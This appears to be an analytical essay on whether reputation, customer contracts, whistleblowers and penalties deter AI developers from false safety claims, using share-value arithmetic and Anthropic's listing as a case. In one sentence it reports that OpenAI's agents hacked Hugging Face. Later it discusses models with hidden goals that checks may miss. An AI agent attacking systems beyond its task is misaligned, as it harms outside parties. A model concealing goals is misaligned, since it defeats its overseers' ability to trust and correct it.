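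Short product lives and the lack of an agreed measure make AI safety claims safer to fake. By the time an outsider finds a problem, the developer may have replaced the model and can say the finding no longer applies. FedEx's emissions target was a single number, so nobody could argue about whether the company had missed it, whereas a developer that promised "appropriate safeguards" can argue for months about whether it provided them.

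Because the market has few sellers, each company gets more attention, which raises *p*. But a customer who wants one of the best models may have only two or three suppliers to choose from, all with similar unaudited claims, which lowers *L*. The evidence that customers return after a scandal may therefore apply fairly well to AI developers.

The most serious difference is in severe harm. Volkswagen could pay for its scandal and survived it, but an AI disaster could cost more than the developer has. Anthropic says in its filing that a catastrophic incident may be too large for any single insurer to cover, and perhaps for the whole insurance industry. The company's owners would lose at most their shares, and the victims would bear the rest. No penalty could then match the harm, even if the claim were easy to prove false.

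Staff can expose problems that the public can't see. In November, more than two dozen sources described internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. The number of people who talked suggests that either company would struggle to keep an embarrassing secret. But the account doesn't identify any specific safety claim as false, so customers who read it have a reason to worry but can't point to a broken promise.

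### Does reputation discipline AI developers?

The best argument that the risk of a fall in share value deters false safety claims is based on the size of the companies. At a value of $1.42 trillion, a fall of 0.34% would cost Anthropic's shareholders about $4.8 billion. If a false claim earned $25 million, that loss would be roughly 190 times the gain, so the claim would lose money on average if the chance of exposure were above about 0.5%. The chance may well be higher than that, because critics follow Anthropic closely and its researchers could easily find other jobs if they spoke out. On this view, we see few exposed lies because developers know that they would lose more by lying than they would gain.

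Developers also sometimes act as if their reputation matters. In October, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's filing that the company would not slow down on its own (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). A month later, Anthropic delayed a training run and said it was moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

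The argument from size is weaker than it looks because a larger company also gains more from a false claim. If just 1% of the rise on 30 November was a reward for the safety promise, that promise was worth $1.9 billion to shareholders. If exposure would lose them $4.8 billion, a false promise would be profitable unless the chance of exposure were above about 40%. The 1% is an assumption, as is the idea that a famous company's false claim would earn only $25 million. The 0.34% loss estimate is also uncertain, since the studies of large European companies found an average loss of about zero.

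Investors have not visibly reacted to experts' disapproval either. Days before Anthropic's listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. The shares then closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, while American indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors who agreed to the offer price had probably already heard the criticism, so the rise shows only that the criticism did not stop a successful listing.

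Customers seem to care more about how well a model works. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 144% to 47% in the third quarter. Mowshowitz mainly blames the quality of its models, but also a strong new model from OpenAI and concerns about how one of Anthropic's models retains data. This is one commentator's opinion, but we would expect concerns about data if business customers punish problems that affect them directly.

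A good safety reputation can even reduce sales. Anthropic warned investors that its dispute with the Pentagon over military use could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. A developer watching this dispute might conclude that it could lose as much money by keeping a safety promise as by breaking it.

OpenAI's change of position on SB 53 is also consistent with both views. The company may have wanted to repair its reputation, or it may have expected stricter rules anyway and preferred to help write them. A company that asks for a law gives up little until the law passes. Anthropic gave up more by delaying, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the decision was proactive and did not follow a particular incident.

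The argument about staff is the hardest to dismiss. Some AI researchers chose their employer for its attitude to safety, whereas oil companies don't depend much on employees who joined because of climate promises. Several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months. If researchers left whenever a developer broke its safety framework, *L* could be much larger than the evidence from greenwashing suggests. Nobody seems to have measured that loss.

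Reputation probably discourages false claims that customers can check and that affect them directly, such as a wrong error rate. It may discourage companies from breaking their safety frameworks where many people would know and some would resign. There is no good reason to expect it to discourage false claims about hidden goals, because a false claim damages a company's reputation only once someone finds out.

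### What would change the result

A customer can raise *L* through its contract, but how much depends heavily on the clause. Suppose the invented developer has 100 business customers that each pay $5 million a year, and its contracts guarantee its published safety statements. If it falsely claims to have followed its framework and all 100 customers use a right to cancel, it loses $500 million of sales but only about $75 million of profit at a 15% margin. Added to the $10 million in the low case, that would deter the lie when 50 people know about it but not when five do. If the developer must instead refund a year's fees, the total loss rises to $510 million, and the lie is unprofitable even at a 10% chance of exposure.

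No single customer could have this effect, but large customers could ask for the same clause together. Anthropic seems to think customers have some bargaining power, since it told investors that the Pentagon dispute might lead them to demand extra contractual protections. A refund clause would do little about hidden goals, because the problem there is exposing them. A bank is better off assuming that a claim about hidden goals could be wrong and limiting which accounts and systems the model can use.

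An investor should change their estimate if a specific, dated safety claim turns out to be false and the developer's shares then fall much further than its rivals' and stay down. Smaller reactions will be nearly impossible to detect. If Anthropic's shares typically vary by 5% a day without any news, researchers would need more than 800 separate events to detect an average loss of 0.34%. Until they have that many, failing to find a penalty is weak evidence that there isn't one.

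Shareholders who discover a false claim also can't easily replace the people responsible. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' holding company has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose trustees have no financial stake generally chooses most of the directors. Other investors can sell their shares or sue. The trustees could act sooner. An investor who saw them remove a director over a misleading safety claim would have good reason to raise their estimate of *L* for managers who make such claims.

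A regulator should match its tools to the kind of claim. Larger penalties would help most with claims about children and claims about safety frameworks. If the false framework claim had a 10% chance of exposure, the total loss would have to exceed $250 million to deter it. That threshold equals the original $10 million plus 240 maximum SB 53 penalties.

Better whistleblower protection could deter false safety claims more than a moderate increase in fines would. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed which employees qualify for protection. Suppose five people know that the developer broke its framework, and better protection doubles each person's chance of speaking up from 2% to 4% a year. The annual chance of exposure then rises from about 10% to 18%. If exposure costs $170 million, the expected loss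 rises from $16 million to $31 million, which makes the lie unprofitable even if the fine stays the same.

Neither change would be enough for hidden goals, because staff can't report what they don't know and the fine would have to reach $25 billion if the chance of exposure were 0.1%. A regulator could instead pay for better detection methods and bar developers from claiming more than their tests support. The worst harm could come before any exposure, so the checks would have to happen before developers use the model, even internally.
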